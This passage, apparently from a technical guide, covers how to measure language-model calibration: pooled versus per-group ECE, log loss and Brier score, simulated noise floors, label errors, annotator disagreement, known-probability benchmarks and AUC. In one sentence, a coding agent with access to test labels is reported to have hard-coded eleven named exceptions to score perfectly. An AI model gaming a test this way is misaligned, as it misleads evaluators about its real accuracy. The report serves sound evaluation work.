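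Yan and Guo found that temperature scaling can lower the pooled ECE while raising the ECE in one subject area. They tested a model with 0.8 billion parameters on 304,822 questions from four areas. It was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions, while its average confidence on medical questions matched its accuracy. They then applied a single fitted temperature to all four areas, which lowered confidence in each. The overconfidence on general questions fell to 1.4 points, but the model became underconfident by 1.1 points on medical questions and 2.0 points on financial ones. The pooled ECE fell from 1.07% to 0.28%, but the ECE on medical questions rose from 0.17% to 1.13%. After scaling, the ECE in each area was between 1.1% and 4.0%.

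Comparing the pooled ECE with the average of the groups' ECEs, weighted by their numbers of questions, shows how much error has cancelled. If the bin edges are the same throughout, the pooled ECE cannot exceed this average. The released version of the same model had an ECE of 0.19% on yes/no questions, 0.58% on choice questions and 1.67% on score questions. The weighted average was 0.54% and the pooled ECE was 0.27%, so pooling cancelled half of the error.

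Even without cancellation, a pooled ECE mostly reflects the largest group. Medical questions made up about two-thirds of Yan and Guo's test and legal questions only 1.4%, so the model's calibration on legal questions barely affects the pooled ECE. Anyone who uses the model for legal work needs a separate ECE for legal questions.

An evaluation must therefore report the ECE and the signed gap for each question type and each subject. Sharma and colleagues recommend measuring every recurring question separately. Jev was underconfident on all six questions in their main calibration test, but overconfident on another that asked about the intent behind requests to a chatbot. The amount of data limits how finely the results can be divided, since a group with few answers can show a large error by chance.

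The same applies to the options of a choice question. A model may be overconfident whenever it chooses "billing" and underconfident whenever it chooses "sales". Nixon and colleagues tried a correction that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on separate data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it cut the ECE from 0.024 to 0.007. The average of the errors computed separately for each class fell only from 0.030 to 0.021. The correction directly adjusts the binned quantity that ECE measures, so the drop in ECE overstated the improvement.

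### Log loss and the Brier score

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can get an ECE near zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. Such confidence doesn't help identify mistakes. Better grouping can't remove this weakness, and smooth ECE has it too.

Log loss and the Brier score don't reward this. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 on the right answer gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.61. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome. For a yes/no question, the squared difference is (p − y)², where p is now the probability of yes and y is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 otherwise. For a multiple-choice question, the tester adds up the squared differences over all the options. Lower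 is better for both.

The two scores are what statisticians call strictly proper. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, define a proper loss as one whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of yes is q and the model reports p, the expected score is

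q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If a model reports confidence p in an answer whose true chance of being correct is q, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the score is lowest there. The expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is again at p = q. With a true chance of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected log loss of 0.61 and an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.76 and 0.25.

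Suppose a model is right on 90% of its easy questions and 50% of its hard ones, with equally many of each. The table compares reporting confidences of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones with always reporting 0.7, the model's average accuracy. Each score treats an answer as either right or wrong.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on easy questions, 0.5 on hard ones | 0 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
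| 0.7 on every question | 0 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

Log loss and the Brier score also depend on accuracy, so they can improve while calibration gets worse. From Yan and Guo's 0.8-billion-parameter model to their 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.0%, log loss fell from 0.431 to 0.371 and the Brier score fell from 0.224 to 0.191, but the pooled ECE rose from 0.27% to 1.00%. The larger model's probabilities are more useful overall but match accuracy less closely, which a tester who looked only at log loss would miss. Statisticians can split the Brier score into a calibration part and a part that reflects how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones.

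Published scores may not be comparable if papers use different Brier formulas or handle zero probabilities differently in log loss. For a question with two options, summing the squared differences over both options gives twice the score from the yes/no formula, so the same model can have a Brier score of 0.10 in one paper and 0.20 in another. Log loss is infinite if the model gives the right answer a probability of zero, so one such answer makes the average infinite. Sharma and colleagues therefore raise any probability below 0.0001 to that value, which caps the loss on a question at 9.21. The capped score is no longer strictly proper at the extremes, because a model gets the same score whether it reports zero or 0.0001.

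A proper loss can also be used to measure calibration alone. The tester fits a function that corrects the model's confidence, applies it to answers not used in the fitting, and records how much the loss falls. If the correction is the best possible, the fall equals the calibration error. Berta and colleagues extend this idea to the quantity that ECE estimates. Their fitted function only has to indicate whether each confidence is too high or too low. The tester takes the confidence minus the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) when the confidence is judged too high, and the result minus the confidence when it is judged too low. The average of these differences estimates the calibration error without bins, and adding up the two kinds separately shows how much of the error is overconfidence and how much is underconfidence.

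When the fitted function gets the direction wrong, the estimate falls, so on average it never exceeds the true error. Binned ECE usually overestimates the true error, so the two are useful together. In Berta and colleagues' own benchmark, where they knew the true error, their method was among the most accurate of 17 for two-option questions. The method takes more work than ECE and needs enough answers to fit the function.

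### What to compute for each question type

For multiple-choice questions, the tester uses the probability of the model's top answer and whether that answer is right. This is enough if the software acts only on the top answer, but it leaves the other options untested. For example, two models may both give "billing" a probability of 0.6, while one gives the remaining 0.4 to "sales" and the other to "fraud". If a 0.4 chance of fraud would trigger an investigation, the tester should also compare the probabilities the model gives "fraud" with how often "fraud" is the right answer.

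For yes/no questions, the tester should compare the model's probability of yes, P(yes), in each bin with the share of questions whose right answer is yes, because top-answer confidence can hide a bias towards one answer. Suppose a model gives 100 questions a P(yes) of 0.8, and 70 of the right answers are yes. It gives another 100 a P(yes) of 0.2, and 10 of the right answers are yes. Its top-answer confidence is always 0.8, and it is right 70 + 90 = 160 times out of 200, so its top-answer ECE is zero. But its P(yes) is 10 points too high in both groups, so the ECE computed from P(yes) is 0.10.

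*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes the matching reliability diagram, with P(yes) on one axis and the share of yes answers on the other. Points below the diagonal mean that P(yes) is too high. On the left half of the diagram, where the model answers no, such points mean that the model is underconfident.

Calibration matters most near the probability at which the software changes its decision. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, missing a phishing email counted as much as 20 false alarms, so the rule with the lowest expected loss was to flag every email with a P(yes) above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev was underconfident and gave nearly all legitimate emails a P(yes) above this threshold. The rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, though only about half were phishing.

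The tester should also use the probabilities that the software will receive. The code that Geuter and colleagues use to serve their models moves any P(yes) between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. A P(yes) of 0.55 becomes 0.801, so an ECE computed before this step doesn't describe the served model.

For score questions, the tester computes the top-answer ECE as for choice questions and adds the ranked probability score, which takes the order of the levels into account. At each boundary between levels, it compares the total probability the model gave to the levels below with the truth, which is 1 if the right level is below the boundary and 0 otherwise. For K levels with probabilities p_i, where y_i is 1 for the right level and 0 for the others,

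RPS = 1/(K − 1) · Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} ( Σ_{i=1}^{k} (p_i − y_i) )².

Suppose customer frustration has four levels (calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated and angry) and the customer is angry. One model gives 0.7 to frustrated and 0.3 to angry, and another gives 0.7 to calm and 0.3 to angry. Both are wrong at 70% confidence, with the same log loss and Brier score. The first model is off by 0.7 at one of the three boundaries between levels, so its ranked probability score is 0.49 / 3 = 0.16. The second is off by 0.7 at all three and scores 0.49.

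The ranked probability score (RPS) is also proper, and it also improves with accuracy, so it can't replace ECE. Geuter and colleagues include it in the calibration score they report on OpenDecisions. They convert ECE to a scale on which zero error gets 100 points and an error of 0.5 gets 0. They use top-answer ECE for hard choice questions and the ECE of P(yes) for yes/no questions. For score questions, they average the top-answer ECE points with 100 × (1 − RPS). The overall result is the average of the three types. A model that becomes more accurate on score questions can therefore gain calibration points even if its confidence matches its accuracy no better than before.

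## Working out the noise floor

A perfectly calibrated model almost never has an ECE of exactly zero. If it gives ten answers at 80% confidence, the chance that exactly eight are right is only 30%, and the share of right answers misses 80% by about 10 percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute size of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. A test's noise floor is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show on it. An ECE of 0.05 is strong evidence of miscalibration if the floor is 0.01, but no evidence if the floor is 0.05.

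### Simulating a calibrated model

The tester can find the floor with a simulation that needs only the confidences already recorded:

1. Treat each stated confidence as the true chance that the answer is right.
2. For every answer, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and mark the answer right if the number is below the confidence. An answer at 0.8 then counts as right in 80% of draws.
3. Compute the ECE of these simulated results with the same bins as in the real test.
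4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times.
5. Compare the measured ECE with the mean and the 95th percentile of the thousand simulated values.

The mean of the resampled ECEs is the noise floor. A calibrated model exceeds their 95th percentile only one time in twenty, so a measured ECE above that percentile is evidence of miscalibration. An ECE below it doesn't prove that the model is calibrated, because the noise floor is high on a small test and a large calibration error can go undetected. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007) used the same kind of resampling on weather forecasts to show how far each point of a reliability diagram could stray from the diagonal by chance.

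The simulated draws have to match the version of ECE being computed. If ECE is computed from the probability of yes, the tester draws yes or no with that probability. For a score question, drawing a level from the model's level probabilities also gives the ranked probability score that a calibrated model would get. A tester who checks many question types can expect a few high values. If twelve independent types are all perfectly calibrated, at least one exceeds its 95th percentile 46% of the time.

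### How large a test has to be

A formula gives roughly the same answer as the simulation and helps in planning a test. If each of the n answers in a bin has a chance p of being right, the bin's accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. A bin with a share w of all N answers has n = wN, so adding up the bins gives

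noise floor ≈ √(2/(πN)) · Σ_b √(w_b · p_b(1 − p_b)).

If ten bins hold equal numbers of answers with confidences around 0.8, p(1 − p) is about 0.16. With 500 questions, the noise floor is then 0.045 and the 95th percentile is about 0.063. With 5,000 questions, the floor falls to 0.014. If the tester divides 500 questions equally among choice, yes/no and score questions, the floor for each type is 0.078. Halving the floor takes four times as many questions, and reaching 0.01 would take about 10,000 for each type.

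The floor also rises with the number of bins. For the same 500 questions, it is 0.032 with five equal bins and 0.064 with twenty. It falls as a calibrated model's confidence approaches 1, because the model's accuracy then varies less by chance. If all 500 answers fall in one bin, the floor is 0.014 at a confidence of 0.8 and 0.004 at 0.99. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore get a higher ECE than another perfectly calibrated model on the same questions because it is less confident.

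The formula is inaccurate for bins that contain only a few answers, all with confidence near certainty. For ten answers at 0.99, it gives an average gap of 0.025, but the exact value is 0.018. It is good enough for choosing the size of a test, but the published floor should come from the simulation.

Both methods assume that answers are independent. This fails when questions share a text or a template, because the model then tends to get them right or wrong together. To include this in the simulation, the tester can draw one standard normal number g for each template and another, t, for each question, and combine them as √r·g + √(1 − r)·t. The answer counts as right if the result is below Φ⁻¹(c), where c is the model's confidence and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Each answer is still right as often as its confidence implies, but answers from the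 same template tend to be right or wrong together. The tester sets r so that simulated results are as strongly correlated within templates as the real ones.

### Calibration error as a multiple of the floor

Sharma and colleagues compare every ECE in their benchmark with this floor, which they call the null ECE. They redraw the labels 200 times and divide the measured ECE by the mean of the simulated values. A perfectly calibrated model gets a ratio of 1 on average and up to about 1.5 by chance. With 500 questions, their floors ranged from 0.002, where answers were nearly certain, to 0.049, for score questions on which the model spread its probability widely. A raw ECE of 0.04 could therefore be due to chance where the floor is highest, but it is twenty times the lowest floor.

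Nearly all the models' errors were above the noise floor. The table lists the ratios for some of them, measured on 500 support tickets or 500 emails.

| Model | Ticket priority | Urgency of email | Is it phishing? | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 1.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
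| Gemma 4 31B, limited to option letters | 25.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

The ratio measures how hard it is to explain the error by chance, not how large the error is. Jev has similar ratios for priority and urgency. But Sharma and colleagues found a smooth calibration error of 0.081 for priority and only 0.004 for urgency, where Jev answered every question correctly with near certainty. The urgency error hardly matters in practice, so a report should give both the ECE and the floor. If every answer is right at a confidence of 1, both are zero and the ratio is undefined.

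A ratio near 1 doesn't make a model useful. Laya's ratio of 1.3 on ticket priority is within the range of chance, but its accuracy was 38%, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common level. The largest Kev model is a better example of good calibration. On questions about whether a request complied with a written policy, it was right 85% to 90% of the time and had ratios of 1.2 to 1.4.

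These comparisons draw each ticket's result independently. If results within each of the 15 ticket templates had a correlation of 0.3, and all tickets from a template fell in the same bin, the noise floor would be about 3.3 times higher. Jev's ratio of 2.2 on ticket priority would then no longer stand out.

### Correcting for chance

Subtracting the floor from the measured ECE gives much too low an estimate of the true error when the model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model is 5 points overconfident in each of the ten bins in the 500-question example, so its true ECE is 0.05. Its measured ECE will average about 0.064, and subtracting the floor of 0.045 leaves 0.019. For a model that is 10 points overconfident, the measured ECE averages 0.103, and subtraction leaves 0.058 instead of 0.10. Subtraction removes too much because chance adds less to ECE when the true gaps are large. When the gaps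 are near zero, any chance deviation counts as error, but chance shrinks some large gaps and widens others, so most of its effect cancels.

The same example shows how weak a test with 500 questions is. The average ECE of 0.064 is barely above the 95th percentile of 0.063, so the test would miss a 5-point overconfidence about half the time. The signed gap would reveal it about four times in five. Its average is zero for a calibrated model, so it has no noise floor, and its standard deviation is only 0.018. It can't detect errors that cancel between bins, so the tester still needs ECE.

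Debiased estimators remove the effect of chance from the squared gap, where the correction is simple. The squared difference between a bin's confidence and its accuracy exceeds the true squared gap by p(1 − p)/n on average. The tester can estimate this excess from the bin's own accuracy and subtract it:

Σ_b w_b · [ (acc(b) − conf(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1) ].

Suppose a bin has 50 answers, a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.70. Subtracting the correction of 0.0043 from the squared gap of 0.0100 leaves 0.0057, and the square root gives a corrected gap of 0.076. If the accuracy were 0.76, the result of the subtraction would be negative. The estimate can average zero for a calibrated model only if some values are negative, so rounding them up to zero brings back some of the bias. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) studied this estimator in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*.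 The estimator targets the root-mean-square error described in the previous section, so its results aren't directly comparable with an ordinary ECE.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin as usual but choose the bins differently. They put the same number of answers in every bin and use as many bins as they can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This reduces the effect of chance but does not eliminate it.

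Bootstrap intervals work badly when the ECE is small. The accuracies in the original test set already differ from the true ones by chance, and each resample adds more random error. In the 500-question example, a perfectly calibrated model has an average measured ECE of 0.045. Its bootstrap values average about 0.064, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.09, so it can almost never include the true value of zero.

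Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, confirmed in simulations that bootstrap intervals miss the true calibration error too often, especially when that error is small. They constructed an interval for the squared calibration error instead. An answer's error is its result minus its confidence, and they debias their estimate with a method related to multiplying the errors of two different answers in a bin and averaging the products. Independent chance errors cancel in this average, but a shared tendency towards overconfidence does not.

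The difficulty is that the estimate's random variation shrinks faster with the number of questions when the model is calibrated than when it is miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues therefore derive both cases and add zero to the interval whenever the data are compatible with perfect calibration. If the interval includes zero, the test doesn't distinguish the model from a calibrated one. General methods such as subsampling also avoid the bootstrap's problem, but they produced longer intervals. An ordinary bootstrap is fine for the signed gap, as long as it keeps related questions together.

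### Mistakes in the labels

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. If some are wrong, a calibrated model will seem miscalibrated however many questions the test has. Suppose a random 5% of the labels on two-option questions are wrong. A calibrated model that is right 95% of the time agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and it looks 4.5 points overconfident. At a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy is 77%, and at 50% the wrong labels make no difference.

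To include label errors in the simulation, the tester reverses each simulated result with 5% probability before computing the ECE. If a question has K options, the label error rate is ε, and mislabels are spread evenly over the wrong options, a right result becomes wrong with probability ε and a wrong one becomes right with probability ε/(K − 1). The table shows the effect in the example with ten equal bins and confidences around 0.8, calculated with the normal approximation.

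| Questions | Floor, correct labels | 95th percentile | Floor, 5% flipped | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 0.078 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.119 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.033 |

With 500 questions, wrong labels add little to the noise floor compared with chance. With 50,000, they account for almost all of it, and adding more questions won't lower it below 0.03.

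The label error rate is uncertain too. If experts carefully relabel 200 randomly chosen questions and find ten wrong labels, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The tester can allow for this by drawing a different rate from that range in each run of the simulation. The signed gap needs the same treatment, since wrong labels can also hide miscalibration. A model with 77% confidence that is right 80% of the time is underconfident, but if 5% of labels are flipped, its measured accuracy drops to 77% and it looks perfectly calibrated.

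If the tester knows how often each annotator errs, it is possible to correct the measured ECE. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, do this for yes/no questions. Suppose an annotator says yes to a share a of the questions whose true answer is no, and to a share b of those whose true answer is yes. They replace each label A, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, by

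U = (A − a) / (b − a).

One simulated annotator says yes to 8% of the questions whose true answer is no (a = 0.08) and to 84% of those whose true answer is yes (b = 0.84), so the correction counts a yes as 1.21 and a no as −0.11. If the true answer to 70% of the questions in a bin is yes, this annotator says yes to 61.2% of them, and the corrected labels again average 0.70. The tester can estimate error rates without experts from how often three annotators agree, provided the annotators err independently and the tester can assume which way at least one of them leans.

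Hanada and Futami also simulated a perfectly calibrated predictor with 8,000 questions and three annotators, and the corrected ECE still averaged at least 0.013. The correction removes the bias from wrong labels but amplifies the random error that remains. The less informative an annotator is, the smaller b − a becomes and the more weight each label carries.

Ignoring label mistakes can make a model's calibration worse when a developer uses the labels to adjust it. On four tabular datasets with simulated annotators, fitting a temperature to the averaged noisy labels raised the ECE against the original labels on all four, including from 0.066 to 0.122 on a dataset about income. Fitting to corrected labels lowered the ECE on three of the datasets, to 0.030 on the income one, but raised it on the fourth. In a test on images labelled by real people, adjusting the probabilities to the raw votes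 made the model score better against the votes and worse against the reference labels. Correcting for label mistakes reversed both changes.

### Disagreement between annotators

People may also disagree because a question has no single right answer, such as whether a message is rude. Suppose that, for each of many messages, 60% of a large group of annotators would say "rude", and the model gives "rude" a probability of 0.6. Whether the model looks calibrated depends on how many annotators vote on each label. With one annotator per message, 60% of the labels are "rude", matching the model's probability. With a majority vote of three, 65% are "rude", and with a majority vote of a hundred, 97% are. With a very large panel, every label would be "rude", so the model would be right every time and look underconfident by 40 points.

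The tester can simulate majority voting by drawing as many votes from the model's probabilities as each real question had, and taking the majority as the label. With large panels, the resulting noise floor can be so high that the test detects little. It's better to use the vote shares as soft labels, comparing the model's 0.6 with the share of annotators who said "rude".

Vote shares add sampling error. If the true share is 0.7, the share among ten votes misses it by 0.11 on average, and the share among a hundred votes by 0.04. These errors average out over the many questions in a bin when ECE is computed from vote shares, but not in a score that compares the model with the votes question by question. In a yes/no Brier score against ten votes, a model that reports exactly 0.7 still scores 0.021 on average, however many questions there are.

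Collecting few votes per question also exaggerates how much questions differ from one another. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every question, samples of ten votes will make some questions look unanimous and others evenly split. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on simulated questions with known true probabilities. Predictors that closely matched the spread of vote shares could still be far from the spread of true probabilities when there were few votes per question. More votes narrowed the difference.

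Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration against majority labels is the wrong test for questions on which people disagree. A model that reproduced human opinion exactly would fail it, as in the example with 0.6. They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of human judgements on each question.

The argument is convincing when the goal is to predict the disagreement, but it applies less well when annotators disagree about a fact. Doctors may be divided over a scan, but the patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a model that matched the doctors' votes could be badly wrong. Hanada and Futami take this view and treat every vote as an unreliable report of one hidden answer. The majority label is sometimes the right target, for example when a company removes a post if most of its moderators object.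 The tester has to decide whether the software needs to predict the disagreement, the fact or the majority label before choosing the labels.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) tests how much it matters whether a model's temperature is fitted to majority labels or to individual people's votes. It uses CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 images with about 51 labels each, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgements on each of its questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Dogah fitted both temperatures for each of nine models and scored them against the votes on separate items. The temperature fitted to majority labels gave a worse Brier score in every case, by 0.002 to 0.003 for images, where people mostly agree, and by 0.045 to 0.134 for language.

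Part of this difference probably comes from the questions used to fit the temperatures. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set but the other on half of the vote-labelled test questions, so the second temperature was also better suited to that kind of question. In five of the six language cases, the second temperature gave a lower ECE even against majority labels, which the type of label alone would hardly explain. The models were also small and old by current standards, with at most 340 million parameters, and half of the language results come from models that were right only 50% to 53% of the time with three options.

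### Mistakes shared by the model and the labels

Random label mistakes make a confident model look worse calibrated than it is, while mistakes that the model shares make it look better. Suppose a model is 90% confident and right on 80% of the questions. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the model's answer matches every wrong label, its measured accuracy is 90% and it looks perfectly calibrated. If the label mistakes were instead independent of the model's mistakes and each question had two options, its measured accuracy would be 74%.

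Shared mistakes are likely when a language model wrote the labels, particularly if the tested model was trained on the labeling model's answers. The simulation can't reveal them because it has no information about which labels are wrong. The correction by Hanada and Futami doesn't help either, because it assumes that, for a given true answer, an annotator's error rate doesn't vary with the model's confidence. The remedy is to have people who haven't seen the model's answers check a random sample of labels. The sample needs to include many labels that match the model's answers, since checking only the disagreements would miss every shared mistake.

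Removing doubtful questions can hide overconfidence even if all the remaining labels are correct. Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence. It is right on 95% of 700 clear questions and on 50% of 300 difficult ones, so its accuracy is 81.5% and it is 8.5 points overconfident. A tester then keeps only the questions on which a panel of models agrees, which leaves all the clear questions and 100 of the difficult ones. Accuracy on these 800 is 89.4%, so the measured overconfidence almost disappears, even though users will still ask the same model the difficult questions.

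OpenDecisions, the validation set by Geuter and colleagues, went through this kind of filter, so calibration results on it may be somewhat too favourable. A tester who needs such a filter can keep the rejected questions, have a sample of them carefully labelled, and weight the sample by the share of questions it represents.

Sharma and colleagues handled doubtful labels more openly. They gave a frontier model, Claude Fable 5.1, the text and the questions and compared its answers with the labels their programs had computed. Its answers matched every label on the samples of tickets, emails, logs, policies and search results. On requests to a chatbot, they differed on 10 of 330, all from three templates whose stated rule didn't determine the answer. The researchers kept the affected questions, reported that no accuracy changed by more than 6 points without them, and marked the templates for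 revision. This check depends on one model and could miss mistakes that the model shares with the programs, but it kept the difficult questions in the test.

### Questions with known probabilities

Some tests avoid uncertain labels by using questions whose probabilities are known. The tester then compares the model's confidence with the true chance that its answer is right, rather than with a single outcome. A model that reports every probability exactly has zero error, regardless of the number of questions.

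Dai and colleagues built three simulated worlds for this purpose, covering decisions on scientific papers, loan defaults by companies, and an AI system that may be leaking a secret. In each world, a program draws hidden facts, determines the outcome by a fixed rule, and writes a memo that reveals only some of the facts. The true probability of an outcome given the memo is the total probability of every set of hidden facts that fits both the memo and the outcome, divided by the total probability of every set that fits the memo.

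The probability of a leak is the easiest to work out by hand. An AI system files reports under names that contain 16 random letters. Half the time, it replaces the letter at a certain position with a secret letter. Suppose we know from the memo that the secret letter is one of the eight from a to h, and the letter at that position is in this range. A leaked letter is always in the range, while a random letter is in it 8 times in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore 1 / (1 + 8/26) = 26/34, or about 0.76.

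The models got memos with known outcomes as examples, but none of the probabilities. Dai and colleagues scored them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability p and the reported probability q,

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the part of the expected log loss that better probabilities would have avoided. It is zero only if q equals p. With 25 examples, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average among 16 models for scientific papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the other two worlds. Models built for decisions usually gave the best results for their price.

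More examples didn't always help. On scientific papers, going from no examples to 50 improved Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than it would have by always reporting the overall acceptance rate of 24%. That constant would give a divergence of about 0.36, based on the entropies Dai and colleagues publish, yet it would count as perfectly calibrated under ordinary ECE.

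The known probabilities also make it possible to test the measures themselves. One measure Dai and colleagues tested was multicalibration error, the largest calibration gap across many groups of questions, weighted by group size. When they estimated it from single outcomes, even the true probabilities had a positive error at every sample size. With about 50 groups and ten bins in each, some gap is always large by chance, so a measure based on the largest gap needs its own simulated floor.

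Scoring against single outcomes can also overstate a model's accuracy if the model has seen those outcomes. In one trial, a coding agent with access to the test labels wrote a program that listed eleven exceptions by name and got every question right. No method that uses only the memos can have an expected accuracy above 98.2% on those questions. The program's expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.2%.

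Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Decision*, took their known probabilities from textbook chance problems, such as dice rolls and draws from a hidden state. They wrote 48 problems and presented each with its options in two orders, for 96 cases. In one problem, a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens an empty door that the player didn't choose. The prize is behind the player's first door with probability 1/3 and behind the other closed door with probability 2/3. Jev gave the two doors 0.18 and 0.82. Zhu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model gave them 0.35 and 0.65, which became 0.42 and 0.58 after they applied a temperature fitted on other data.

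The temperature moved that answer away from the truth but improved the results overall. The model's ECE fell from 0.213 to 0.089, and its expected Brier score fell from 0.628 to 0.550. Jev had an ECE of 0.130 and an expected Brier score of 0.595. The expected Brier score can't reach zero here, because even the exact answer to the door problem has an expected score of 0.44.

The comparison of ECEs is unfair to Jev. Zhu and colleagues used the separate confidence field that Jev returns, which was 0.63 for the door problem even though Jev's top probability was 0.82. If Jev had reported 2/3 for the more likely door, the formula for that field would have turned it into 0.33, and a perfect answer would have counted as an error of 0.33. The Brier scores don't have this problem because they use the full probabilities. There are also only 48 problems, and they test whether a model can calculate a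 probability from a complete description, which is different from estimating how reliable its own answers are.

Sharma and colleagues removed the customer's service tier from their support tickets, so that two neighbouring priority levels fitted the text equally well. A calibrated model should then divide its probability between the two. The Kev models did so, but Jev still gave its top level an average probability of 0.89. Jev had been underconfident on the complete tickets, and lowering its temperature to correct that would have made it even more overconfident on the incomplete ones.

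## Ranking quality (AUC) and how it differs from calibration

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. To compute it, the tester compares every right answer with every wrong answer. Suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. There are six pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in all of them except 0.6 against 0.7. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half:

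AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ · tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers).

An AUC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and random confidence gives 0.5 on average. If a model gets every question right, there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, so the AUC is undefined. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above each possible confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, and the area under it equals the result of counting pairs.

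AUC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model in the example halves every confidence, the right answers have 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 and the wrong ones 0.35 and 0.25, and the AUC is still 5/6. But the average confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.35 while accuracy stays at 0.60, so a model that was 10 points overconfident is now 25 points underconfident. If the model instead gives all five answers a confidence of 0.60, which matches its accuracy, the ECE is zero, but the AUC is 0.5 because all six pairs are tied.

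The AUC doesn't depend on scale, so it is useful for comparing confidence measures that have different scales. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose it for this reason in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, where they compared the confidence that models state with the agreement between repeated samples. Stated confidence is often badly scaled, and agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1.

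### Two AUCs for yes/no questions

For yes/no questions, many papers report the AUC of P(yes) against the true answer. This is the chance that a randomly chosen question whose answer is yes has a higher P(yes) than a randomly chosen question whose answer is no. This AUC measures how well the model separates yes from no, while the AUC of confidence measures how well it separates its right answers from its mistakes.

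The AUC of P(yes) can differ widely from the AUC of the model's confidence in its own answers. The earlier model gives 100 questions a P(yes) of 0.8, of which 70 have the answer yes, and another 100 a P(yes) of 0.2, of which 10 do. The AUC of P(yes) is 0.81, but the model's confidence is 0.8 on all 200 questions, so the AUC of confidence is 0.5. A company could use this model's P(yes) to pick out the messages most likely to be phishing, but it couldn't use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

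### When a temperature changes the ranking

When questions have two options, applying the same temperature to all of them can't change how the answers rank by confidence. If d is the gap between the two logits and T is the temperature, confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), which increases with d at any T. The ranking by P(yes) also stays the same, so using a single temperature for all yes/no questions leaves both AUCs unchanged.

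With three or more options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by confidence, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other options. Suppose the logits are 3, 2 and −9 for one question and 3, 1 and 1 for another. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.731 and 0.787, so the model is more confident on the second question. At a temperature of 5, they are 0.524 and 0.427, so it is more confident on the first.

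At very low temperatures, the order of the two questions by confidence depends on the top option's lead over the runner-up, which is 1 for the first question and 2 for the second. At very high temperatures, it depends on the top option's lead over the average of all the options, which is 4.3 for the first and 1.3 for the second. Raising the temperature enough therefore moves the first question above the second, which improves the AUC if the model is right only on the first and worsens it if the model is right only on the second. A tester should recompute the AUC of choice and score questions after fitting a temperature.

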